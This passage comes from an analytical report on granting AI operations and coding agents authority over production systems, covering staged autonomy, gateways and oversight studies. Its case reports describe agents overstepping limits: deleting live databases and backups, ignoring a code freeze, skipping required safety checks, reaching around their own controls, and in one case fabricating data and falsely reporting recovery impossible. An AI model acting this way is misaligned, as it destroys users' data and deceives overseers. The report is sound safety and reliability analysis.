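Several details make the comparison fair. A node gets the same plan throughout an experiment, because its condition at one warning is related to its condition at the next. The count of interruptions starts when Narya chooses a plan, since some plans take longer to begin. The count also includes interruptions on the nodes that received the moved machines, so that harm shifted to other nodes still counts against the plan. A later version of Narya assigns more nodes to the plans that are working well while the experiment is still running.

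Levy and colleagues estimate that, across nine experiments in March 2020, there were 26.2 percent fewer interruptions under Narya than under the old fixed strategy. Always choosing the best available plan would have reduced them by 35.4 percent. Narya had been in production for fifteen months, but Zhao and colleagues wrongly give that as the length of the comparison. The published monthly reductions cover January to August 2020 and are mostly between 20 and 40 percent.

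The engineers had expected reloading the operating system to help nodes with disk errors, but in the experiments it failed on all 51 nodes where it was tried because they did not pass the preliminary checks. For another warning, doing nothing initially looked slightly better than moving the machines. In late March, moving them became consistently better, and the engineers were unsure what had changed. A pre-approved action may therefore stop being the right choice without any visible cause.

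Narya's small set of actions made this evidence possible. Engineers could assign the plans at random because they considered each one acceptable, and a program could count the results. Azure also repeated the same plans often enough to compare them; Narya's software handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day. Suppose a team has three suitable incidents a week and wants to show that an agent cuts the share of failed repairs from 10 to 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 430 incidents with the agent and 430 without, which would take five and a half years. Both the service and the agent would change in that time. If the agent composes a different repair each time, the team may not have comparable cases.

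This evidence does not extend to the payment incident, because Narya targeted hardware and firmware faults, and Levy and colleagues mention memory leaks only as a possible extension. Narya also had failures. Outdated rules flagged many healthy nodes within a short time, and a change in the format of some operating-system signals went unnoticed until a monitor caught it. Narya limits how many nodes it can act on at once, and people still analyse its experiments and update it.

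Its successor, which Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues describe in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, has operated since 2024 and also has a short list of actions. It blocks new work on a suspect node, moves the machines it can, and asks customers to move the rest before a deadline. Microsoft reports that the system reduced reboots by a further 36 percent or more, but the post does not explain how the company measured this.

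### Google: authority that depends on the moment

Google describes language-model agents that have more authority than most of those in the audit. All figures in its account are self-reported. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also use five levels of autonomy but number them differently from Zhao and colleagues.

| Google's level | What the agent does | Closest level in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing; people investigate and act | None |
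| 1, assisted | Monitors, investigates and suggests | L1 or L2 |
| 2, partial | Carries out a change after a person approves it | L3 |
| 3, high | Carries out well-defined repairs without approval | L4 |
| 4, full | Plans several steps, adapts them and manages the whole incident | Beyond L4 |

Google's agent for responding to alerts, AI Operator, works at Google's level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Google does not publish how many it resolved or made worse. After a repair, the agent waits for a set time, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again if the incident continues. In the payment incident, if the wait were short, the agent could stop after a restart that had not fixed the underlying problem.

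AI Operator cannot change production directly. It sends each request to a separate gateway, which first does a dry run, confirms that the action belongs to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. STRATUS has no comparable check on changes by people or other software.

Google also assesses the risk of each action when the agent proposes it, taking into account ongoing deployments, active incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure its target still permits. For example, a target of 99.9 percent availability over 30 days permits about 43 minutes of downtime. Redirecting traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at a quiet hour but dangerous at peak time, when the remaining servers have little spare capacity. If the risk is too high, the gateway lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and asks an engineer.

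Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Google weighs these factors, and some of them can be a reason either to act immediately or to ask an engineer first. If the payment service has two minutes of its error budget left, a wrong rollback would exceed it, but so would waiting for an engineer. A gateway that treats a low budget only as a reason to ask would not account for the harm caused by waiting.

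Google's engineers can also use an emergency control to pause all agent actions, block new ones or withdraw level 3 permission everywhere. Pausing all actions is the bluntest option because it can stop a rollback halfway, as a closing change window can.

Google's strongest evidence concerns advice to engineers. In a randomized comparison, showing engineers a suggested cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent. Google also credits automatically assembled dashboards with a reduction of about 44 percent for the incidents they support. It gives no comparable figure for repairs that AI Operator makes alone, so the evidence, as in the audit, is weakest where the agent has the most authority.

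### Microsoft: moving the controls out of reach

In production, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can read without approval, needs a person's approval for every change and cannot delete anything, according to Microsoft's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026). The article is self-reported and gives no failure rate, but it describes four failures in unusual detail for a vendor.

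In one case, the agent's temporary password for the code-hosting site GitHub expired during a test. The agent read the source code of its own control software, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then stored the new credentials for later use. In another case, the agent had to interpret a test screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition site. If the screenshot had been real, the upload could have sent customer data to an unknown company.

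In the third case, the agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This put the password in two more places, which nobody would think to check when changing it.

The fourth incident did the most direct harm to a running system. The agent was told to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent recalled a similar case where the shutdown had been safe and went ahead. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the agent had permission to shut down the machine. The shutdown tool should have refused to run without all five results.

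None of the four cases involved an attacker. Microsoft concluded that controls are unreliable if the agent can inspect or change them. Its first design kept the agent's controlling software, the agent's passwords and the code the agent wrote on the same machine. Microsoft has since moved that code and the tools to a separate virtual machine, which can contact only approved addresses. If the agent tries to upload a screenshot, the network blocks it.

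Passwords no longer enter that virtual machine either. When a tool needs one, it receives a placeholder that works only once, for one operation at one destination. A program outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for a real credential as the request leaves. This would have prevented the GitHub failure, but it doesn't protect passwords in customers' files or logs. Microsoft is still testing software that removes those before the model reads them.

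A shared agent could also let engineers take actions they aren't authorized to take themselves, such as restarting the payment service. Microsoft therefore limits its agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking. According to the product documentation, *Execute mitigations*, only an administrator can lend the agent temporary permission for an action, and the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights.

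The company considers requiring approval for every change safe but too crude, because restarting a test machine then needs the same approval as shutting down a critical one. It is building a separate guard that scores each operation, its target and the evidence for it, and lets low-risk changes proceed. The article describes this guard as unfinished but also says the agent already takes low-risk actions by itself, so it is unclear what the agent can currently do without approval.

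Microsoft still finds ways around its own controls. In one case, an agent could perform a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an outside server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had connected it. A team that reviews a tool only when approving it would miss such a change.

### Krafton: staying with assistance

Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, has so far decided against autonomous repair. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton engineer Junghun Kim told a conference in June 2026 that AI can still misjudge incidents and that a critical, hard-to-undo action would be too risky. Krafton uses AI to search for causes across several systems and to draft runbooks, incident reports and handover notes, while people make the repairs.

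Krafton reports that its average time to repair an incident fell from 53.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the time to detect one from 8.8 to 1.6. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 by the time of the talk, an annual rate of about 54. Kim attributes the improvement to the company's incident process, including clear code ownership and severity rules, and not to AI, but the effects of the two can't be separated using these figures.

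Krafton's position also makes economic sense. If people already repair faults in ten minutes on average, an autonomous agent can save at most ten minutes per incident on average. Waiting for a person would add little downtime, so the agent would have to be more certain before acting alone. A company that takes an hour to reach an engineer has more to gain from autonomy, but it could also get much of that gain by improving its on-call process.

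Engineers from Getswish, which runs the Swedish payment app Swish, gave similar advice at the same conference. They recommended that teams first collect their incident reports and maintain good runbooks, so that agents have reliable material to read. Getswish's head of platform told TechTarget it was too early to say which of the new agent features the company would use. Two companies at a supplier's conference are too few to show how common this caution is, but neither had a commercial reason to play down what agents can do.

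### How to raise and withdraw authority

Zhao and colleagues recommend raising an agent's authority in stages. The agent first works on past incidents, then investigates live ones without changing anything, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone within narrow limits. The following table applies these stages to the payment rollback, using illustrative criteria.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it must show to move up | What sends it back |
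|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates past incidents without seeing how they ended | Finds the right release more often than existing tools, and hands over when data are missing | – |
| Read-only on live incidents | Investigates alongside engineers and records what it would do | Is as accurate as in replay, without overloading the systems it queries | A new model or a major change to the tools |
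| Supervised action | Prepares the rollback and runs it after approval | 26 correct proposals in a row, which someone confirms the next day | Loss of important telemetry, or a rise in unsupported proposals |
| Limited autonomy | Rolls back alone, starting with one copy | – | An action outside the list, a skipped check, or a record that no longer meets the standard |

The figure of 26 comes from the night-time example, where the agent needed a p of at least 88.9 percent to act alone. An agent with exactly that p would get 26 proposals right in a row less than 5 percent of the time. For the daytime change, where the threshold was 97.2 percent, the same standard requires 107 correct proposals in a row. If one proposal is wrong, the night-time requirement rises from 26 proposals to 41. These numbers hold only if the incidents are independent and resemble future ones, so 26 correct proposals for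 the same memory leak would be much weaker evidence.

A payment team might need two rollbacks a month, so even 26 rollbacks would take more than a year. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to verify automatically. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google give another reason not to start with rollbacks. As AI speeds up coding, they expect dozens of changes to follow a faulty one before anyone notices it. Returning to the old version would remove all of those changes, including security fixes. They prefer switching off the faulty feature through a setting, if the developers have provided one.

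In replay, the team can check whether the agent chose the same repair as the engineer, but not whether a different repair would have worked. Google counts a proposed repair as correct only if it matches the exact details in expert-verified records, such as the program and version. This keeps vague answers from passing, but it can also mark a sound alternative as wrong. Read-only work on live incidents can't show whether a different repair would have worked either, because the test ends when the engineer makes the repair.

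Under supervised action, the team can finally see what the agent's repairs do, but only those a reviewer approves. Suppose 85 percent of the agent's proposals are correct, and the reviewer stops 60 percent of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Of 100 proposals, 91 go ahead and 85 of those succeed, a success rate of 93 percent. A team that counted only completed repairs would conclude that the agent was good enough to act alone at night, although its own accuracy of 85 percent is below the threshold. The team must also count the rejected proposals, after checking whether they were wrong.

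Zhao and colleagues want a review before each promotion to establish which tools the agent can call, which of them change the system, how the agent reports uncertainty, what would trigger a rollback, and which test supports the new level of authority. They treat promotion as a reversible decision about how a system operates, not a permanent property of a model. Permission to restart payment copies therefore doesn't extend to restarting the database.

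An agent should lose authority faster than it gains it. Withdrawing authority by mistake delays some work, while leaving it in place by mistake can cause an outage. A program can therefore demote the agent automatically, but only a person should promote it. If the agent skips a safety check, as Microsoft's did, it should immediately lose its authority for that action, even if the result was harmless.

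Ordinary errors need a more lenient rule. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 repairs. If every mistake led to demotion, few good agents would keep their authority for long. The team can instead recalculate after each mistake whether the record still meets the standard. If the first error comes on the 30th attempt, the agent returns to supervised action until it has 41 attempts with no further error.

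Some changes should lead to reduced permissions for an agent before anything goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to read-only work when its telemetry coverage changes or its unsupported actions increase, and restore its authority only after new tests. They also recommend tracking how often engineers overrule the agent and how often it reverses its own repairs. A new model needs another replay even if it scores better on benchmarks, because the earlier results came from the old model.

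Narya's experiments suggest a way to notice when a once-reliable action stops working. After settling on a plan, Narya kept trying the alternatives on 5 to 10 percent of nodes in experiments where its engineers expected conditions to change. A team could similarly send one in ten eligible incidents, chosen at random, to an engineer instead of the agent. Those incidents would wait longer, but the team would have a controlled comparison in production, which neither of the two L4 systems in the audit had. The team should exclude incidents where the delay could cause serious harm.

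When an agent is demoted, people have to take over its work, possibly in the middle of the night. In Google's design principles, Malesevic and Heiser require every operations agent to have a manual or automated backup, and want business continuity plans to cover AI failures. If the payment team has removed its night shift because the agent handles rollbacks, it can no longer demote the agent safely. The team should keep an engineer on call and test the handover in advance.

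## Case reports: when agents damaged production systems

Google and Microsoft put gateways and separate machines between their operations agents and production. Many of the accidents made public since 2025 involved coding agents that engineers or founders had connected directly to production. These agents mainly write software, but one that can delete a database needs the same limits as an operations agent.

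### Replit: a freeze stated only in words

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it to build a web application for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days when he told it to freeze the code. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted the live database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that it held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

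Lemkin had given the agent two sound rules, a change freeze and an approval requirement, but no software enforced either. He also had some warning, since he complained in his post about the deletion that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

Lemkin says the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. He apparently believed that claim, although The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data. If Lemkin had relied only on the agent's answer, he might have given up on data that could be recovered. After an accident, people should therefore learn about the damage from the platform and its logs, not from the agent that caused it.

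The agent's explanation of why it ran the command also may not reflect the actual cause. Lemkin's screenshots show the agent writing that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this, but a language model produces such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. Replit did not dispute the deletion. Its chief executive apologized, and the company separated development databases from production ones and introduced safer rollbacks. Separating the databases is a better remedy than a more strongly worded freeze, because an agent working on a development copy cannot delete live records even if it ignores every instruction.

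### Kiro: an operator's permissions and no second approval

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS sells and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*). Neither the newspaper nor Amazon explains exactly what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, but one senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

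Amazon confirmed the interruption in a public reply but disputed most of the interpretation.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | One system used by customers | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | The agent chose to delete the environment, and the engineers needed no second approval | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action |
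| Other incidents | An earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

The last row is less contradictory than it looks, because Amazon may accept that the second incident happened but deny that it was an AWS outage. Amazon had told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

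Amazon also said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". These are separate controls, like the run modes and permissions of Microsoft's agent. The broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why nobody stopped it when Kiro should have asked for authorization. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had turned off the authorization request, and Amazon did not say which.

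Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that changes like these would normally have needed a second person's approval. If so, the agent had an engineer's permissions without the usual review. Amazon's response fits this account. If a misconfigured role had been the only problem, correcting it would have been enough, but Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

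### PocketOS: a credential that reached the backups

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realized allowed such deletions.

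The volume held both the live data and the recent backups, so a single command deleted both. Crane said Railway's interface had not asked for confirmation and the newest backup he could recover was three months old, according to Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually got the data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, who stepped in after Crane's post began to spread.

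Three limits failed. The token allowed more than its owners knew, the provider's interface executed an irreversible command immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the data. The third failure turned an outage into a possible loss of three months of records. Under the rule for acting and asking, PocketOS had badly underestimated L, the loss from a wrong action. A nightly copy in a separate account that the agent's token could not reach would have limited the loss to one day.

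The Verge advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own account. People argued more about who was to blame than about what had happened. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that Crane held Cursor and Claude responsible, while many readers blamed Crane himself. Tom's Hardware adds that Crane also complained about Railway.

### Agents that mistook one environment for another

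An agent can also do serious damage when it mistakes a production system for one where its task would be harmless. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live site, including the network, the services and a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Because of the mistake, the automation misidentified which systems were real, and a clean-up of duplicates erased the production system.

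Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed safety checks. A person reading the list of systems due for deletion might have recognized the production database, which the agent could not easily have done from the same faulty information.

The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar mistake by the newer model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test database. This time the backups restored only part of the data. A team that has never practised restoring its backups may not discover such gaps until it needs the data.

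A third case, from September 2026, shows how a false belief can arise even when the user has stated the boundary clearly. A developer asked Claude to repair stock-option analysis software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When Claude cleaned up the test copy, it followed the junctions and also deleted the originals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that about 55,550 files were deleted, of which 48,218 were live. The deletion also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them, and the developer had no remote backup.

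This report's only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the files belonged to one person's project, not to a running service. The mechanism is still plausible and relevant to operations. The agent apparently tried to follow the instruction but misidentified the files it covered. A clearer instruction would not have helped, but an account without permission to delete the original files would have blocked the command.

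### Amazon's shop: old advice and a person who followed it

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from paying or seeing prices for about six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

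In a second public reply, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say that this was the six-hour outage, so they may be separate incidents.

The tool in this incident worked as a copilot, at L1, and a person carried out the action. The tool's low authority did not prevent the damage because the weak point was documentation confidence, and the engineer had no better information than the agent. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. It also concedes that its systems allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have", a separate weakness that a better wiki would not fix.

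Accounts of Amazon's new approval rules conflict. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, which says that junior and mid-level engineers need sign-off from a more senior engineer for any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need such sign-off. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

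If the reset covers every engineer who changes those systems, with or without AI, it is consistent with Amazon's denial. The briefing note contradicts the denial unless Amazon dropped the requirement or never put it into effect.

A rule tied to the system is also easier to enforce than one tied to the use of AI. A deployment tool can identify which system a change affects, but it cannot detect whether the engineer took advice from an agent an hour earlier. The engineer who trusted the wiki might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted. Two reviews would have helped only if one reviewer knew the page was out of date.

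### User error or AI error

In the Kiro case, Amazon argues in its defence that a developer with the same access could have caused the same outage, with or without AI. Amazon is right about access, because the systems would have accepted every deletion command described here from a person too. People also destroyed production databases long before AI agents existed.

However, the argument doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do the same. An engineer asked to repair Cost Explorer might have considered deleting the whole environment and rejected the idea, or asked a colleague first. A developer who finds a stray token might wonder who owns it before using it. These are guesses, and some engineers would have been just as careless. A company could test this by giving engineers and agents the same faults and access in a test environment, then counting how often each group chooses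 a destructive repair.

Each accident needed both a bad decision and the power to carry it out, so neither "user error" nor "AI error" is a full explanation. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, or if its role had not allowed it to delete the environment, Cost Explorer would have stayed up. It is more useful to ask who could have changed each condition. The company that runs an agent controls its permissions, approvals and backups, and can fix them today. The company that builds the model or the agent can make destructive choices less likely. A cloud provider can delay deletions or keep backups separately. Amazon both builds and runs Kiro, so it is still responsible for the agent's choice even if the permissions were at fault. It also has a commercial reason to stress the permissions, since it sells the agent. Crane had the opposite incentive, because his customers were waiting for an explanation.

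Access control remains the better place for a team to start, because the Claude Opus 5 case suggests that newer models can still confuse production with a test environment.

Speed further weakens the comparison with a human. The 48,218 live files disappeared in a little over 100 seconds. If the developer had taken ten seconds to notice the problem and stop the agent, more than 4,500 files would have been gone. Watching the agent would have helped even less at PocketOS, because one command deleted everything. A person can also start a fast script, but usually has to write it first and may reconsider before running it. An agent can go from an error message to a deletion without that pause, so either the check has to come before the command or the deletion has to take effect only after a delay.

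The number of actions matters too. In an invented example, a team's engineers make 1,000 risky changes a year, and one of those changes damages production. An agent causes damage half as often per change but makes 20,000 changes a year. The team now has ten accidents a year instead of one, yet a company that reports only the error rate per change would call this an improvement.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) compares an on-call agent to automation in a control system, since both act on a system to keep it healthy. He considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built. Adding one to a service therefore adds a component that can fail in ways its operators have not seen. He was responding to Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should be the first responders and page a human only when they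 cannot solve a problem.

### How often it happens

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. The Replit deletion showed that an agent may break a freeze it was given as an instruction, and the PocketOS case showed that one credential can delete both data and backups. A team with either arrangement has reason to change it, however rare such accidents are.

Case reports cannot show how often agents damage production systems, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without harm. Ten known accidents would be alarming in 10,000 changes to production systems but reassuring in 100 million. Publicity also distorts the count, because a founder's story about an agent's written confession can reach millions of readers, while a company has little reason to disclose that its agent restarted the wrong server. The Cost Explorer outage became widely known only because employees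 spoke to a newspaper.

The largest outages of 2026 mostly had causes other than AI agents. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems. In November, Microsoft 365 and several other large services failed within a week. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that in most cases a system upgrade had gone wrong, and that neither cyberattacks nor rogue AI, which many people on social media had blamed, was responsible. Microsoft also said that its outage was not an AI-agent incident, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*.

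These lists cover only very large outages, and few companies let agents change systems of that size on their own. A low number of accidents may therefore reflect how little authority agents have had rather than how safe they are.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is one of the few companies that could check, because it has many engineers and agents working on similar systems. For tasks of similar difficulty, it would need to compare how many changes each group made, what share caused harm and how severe the harm was, but it has published none of these figures.

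## Studies of the people who supervise agents

After Kiro deleted the environment behind Cost Explorer, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Review works only if the reviewer notices what the agent and its user missed. People have supervised automatic machinery in factories and cockpits for decades, and researchers have studied how well they do it. Newer figures cover people who approve AI agents' actions, but most of these figures come from software development, not operations.

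### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. They need more skill than usual at that point because something is already wrong, but automation has given them less practice.

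Operators gradually lose control skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

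Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer called at three in the morning doesn't have that time. The agent's summary can help her catch up, but she is also supposed to check it.

Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault until the system can no longer compensate for it. Repeated restarts hide the memory leak in the payment service in this way.

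Her most serious objection is that a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that the computer decided well. The person cannot follow every step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. For an operations agent, this is a reason to have the engineer check the two or three facts a rollback depends on, not all 40 queries behind it.

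Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisits it three decades later and uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses, usually correctly. When the computer failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people without the computer. When it recommended something wrong, its users followed the recommendation about 65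 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

The effect is smaller in some other settings. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, combined studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If doctors without advice would make 20 errors in 100 cases, wrong advice would raise this to about 25. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

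The report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Approving an agent's rollback is also easier than rejecting it, because approval takes one click and rejection may commit the engineer to an hour of investigation.

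There is little direct evidence on engineers who check an agent's diagnoses. *PACE-LM* (2023), an early attempt to estimate how far engineers could trust GPT-4's diagnoses of cloud incidents, noted that trusting the model blindly is risky but ignoring it wastes its correct answers. In their runbook study at Amazon, D'Antonio and Xie briefly trained all eight engineers to read the agent's output and told them they remained the decision-makers. The study mainly measured resolution times and runbook changes, which don't show how often the engineers caught a wrong diagnosis.

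Security teams, like IT operations teams, investigate alerts under time pressure. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model took less effort and were easier to read. Over-reliance on the model was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 security practitioners.

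### What people approve

The largest measurements come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so they concern software development. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the requests were bad. Testing how carefully people review requires inserting requests known to be bad and checking whether people reject them.

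Anthropic commissioned such a test. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. If on-call engineers did as badly, q in the rule for acting and asking would be about 0.14, not 0.9.

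A classifier, a model that judges each command in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding their judgement would hardly have helped.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many similar requests. The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because they missed about five out of six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

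The test probably makes human review look worse than it would be for a payment service. The testers had none of their own systems at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing approval requests with its classifier by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier test, the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Engineers are better placed to know what they agreed to, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

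People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Part of this increase may only reflect people switching off a default setting they disliked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

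*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes these figures to mean that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. This is plausible for coding, where a user can stop an agent that is going wrong and restore the old files. In operations, interrupting works while an agent is investigating, but would not have saved the PocketOS database, which a single command deleted.

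In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A team that gives an agent more autonomy because engineers keep approving its proposals may therefore be mistaking fatigue for trust.

### Review under a heavier load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technical head set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes over 28 months. The evidence also comes from software development, and from one company.

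| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate how much code got no human attention, because the total also grew. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment.

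Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. The automated reviewers may have caught as much as people had, or silent approvals may never have caught much, so losing some of them made little difference. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses defects and incidents that nobody traces back to a change, so some damage may be hidden. Their result rules out a sudden collapse in quality but does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

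### How many requests one person can check

Reviewers of operations agents can run out of time in the same way. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, an engineer receives 120 approval requests. If she does nothing else, she has four minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 of them.

Suppose 20 of the requests are high-loss changes, where an error costs $200,000, and 100 are low-loss changes, where an error costs $8,000. One in ten requests in each group is wrong. Without any review, the expected loss would be $480,000. A four-minute look catches 30 percent of errors, and a proper check catches 90 percent.

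| Policy | Review time in the shift | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Look at all 120 for four minutes each | 480 min | $336,000 |
| Check the first 48 properly and let the rest through unread | 480 min | $307,200 |
| Check only the 20 high-loss requests | 200 min | $120,000 |
| Approve common types in advance and check the other 30 requests | 300 min | $76,800 |

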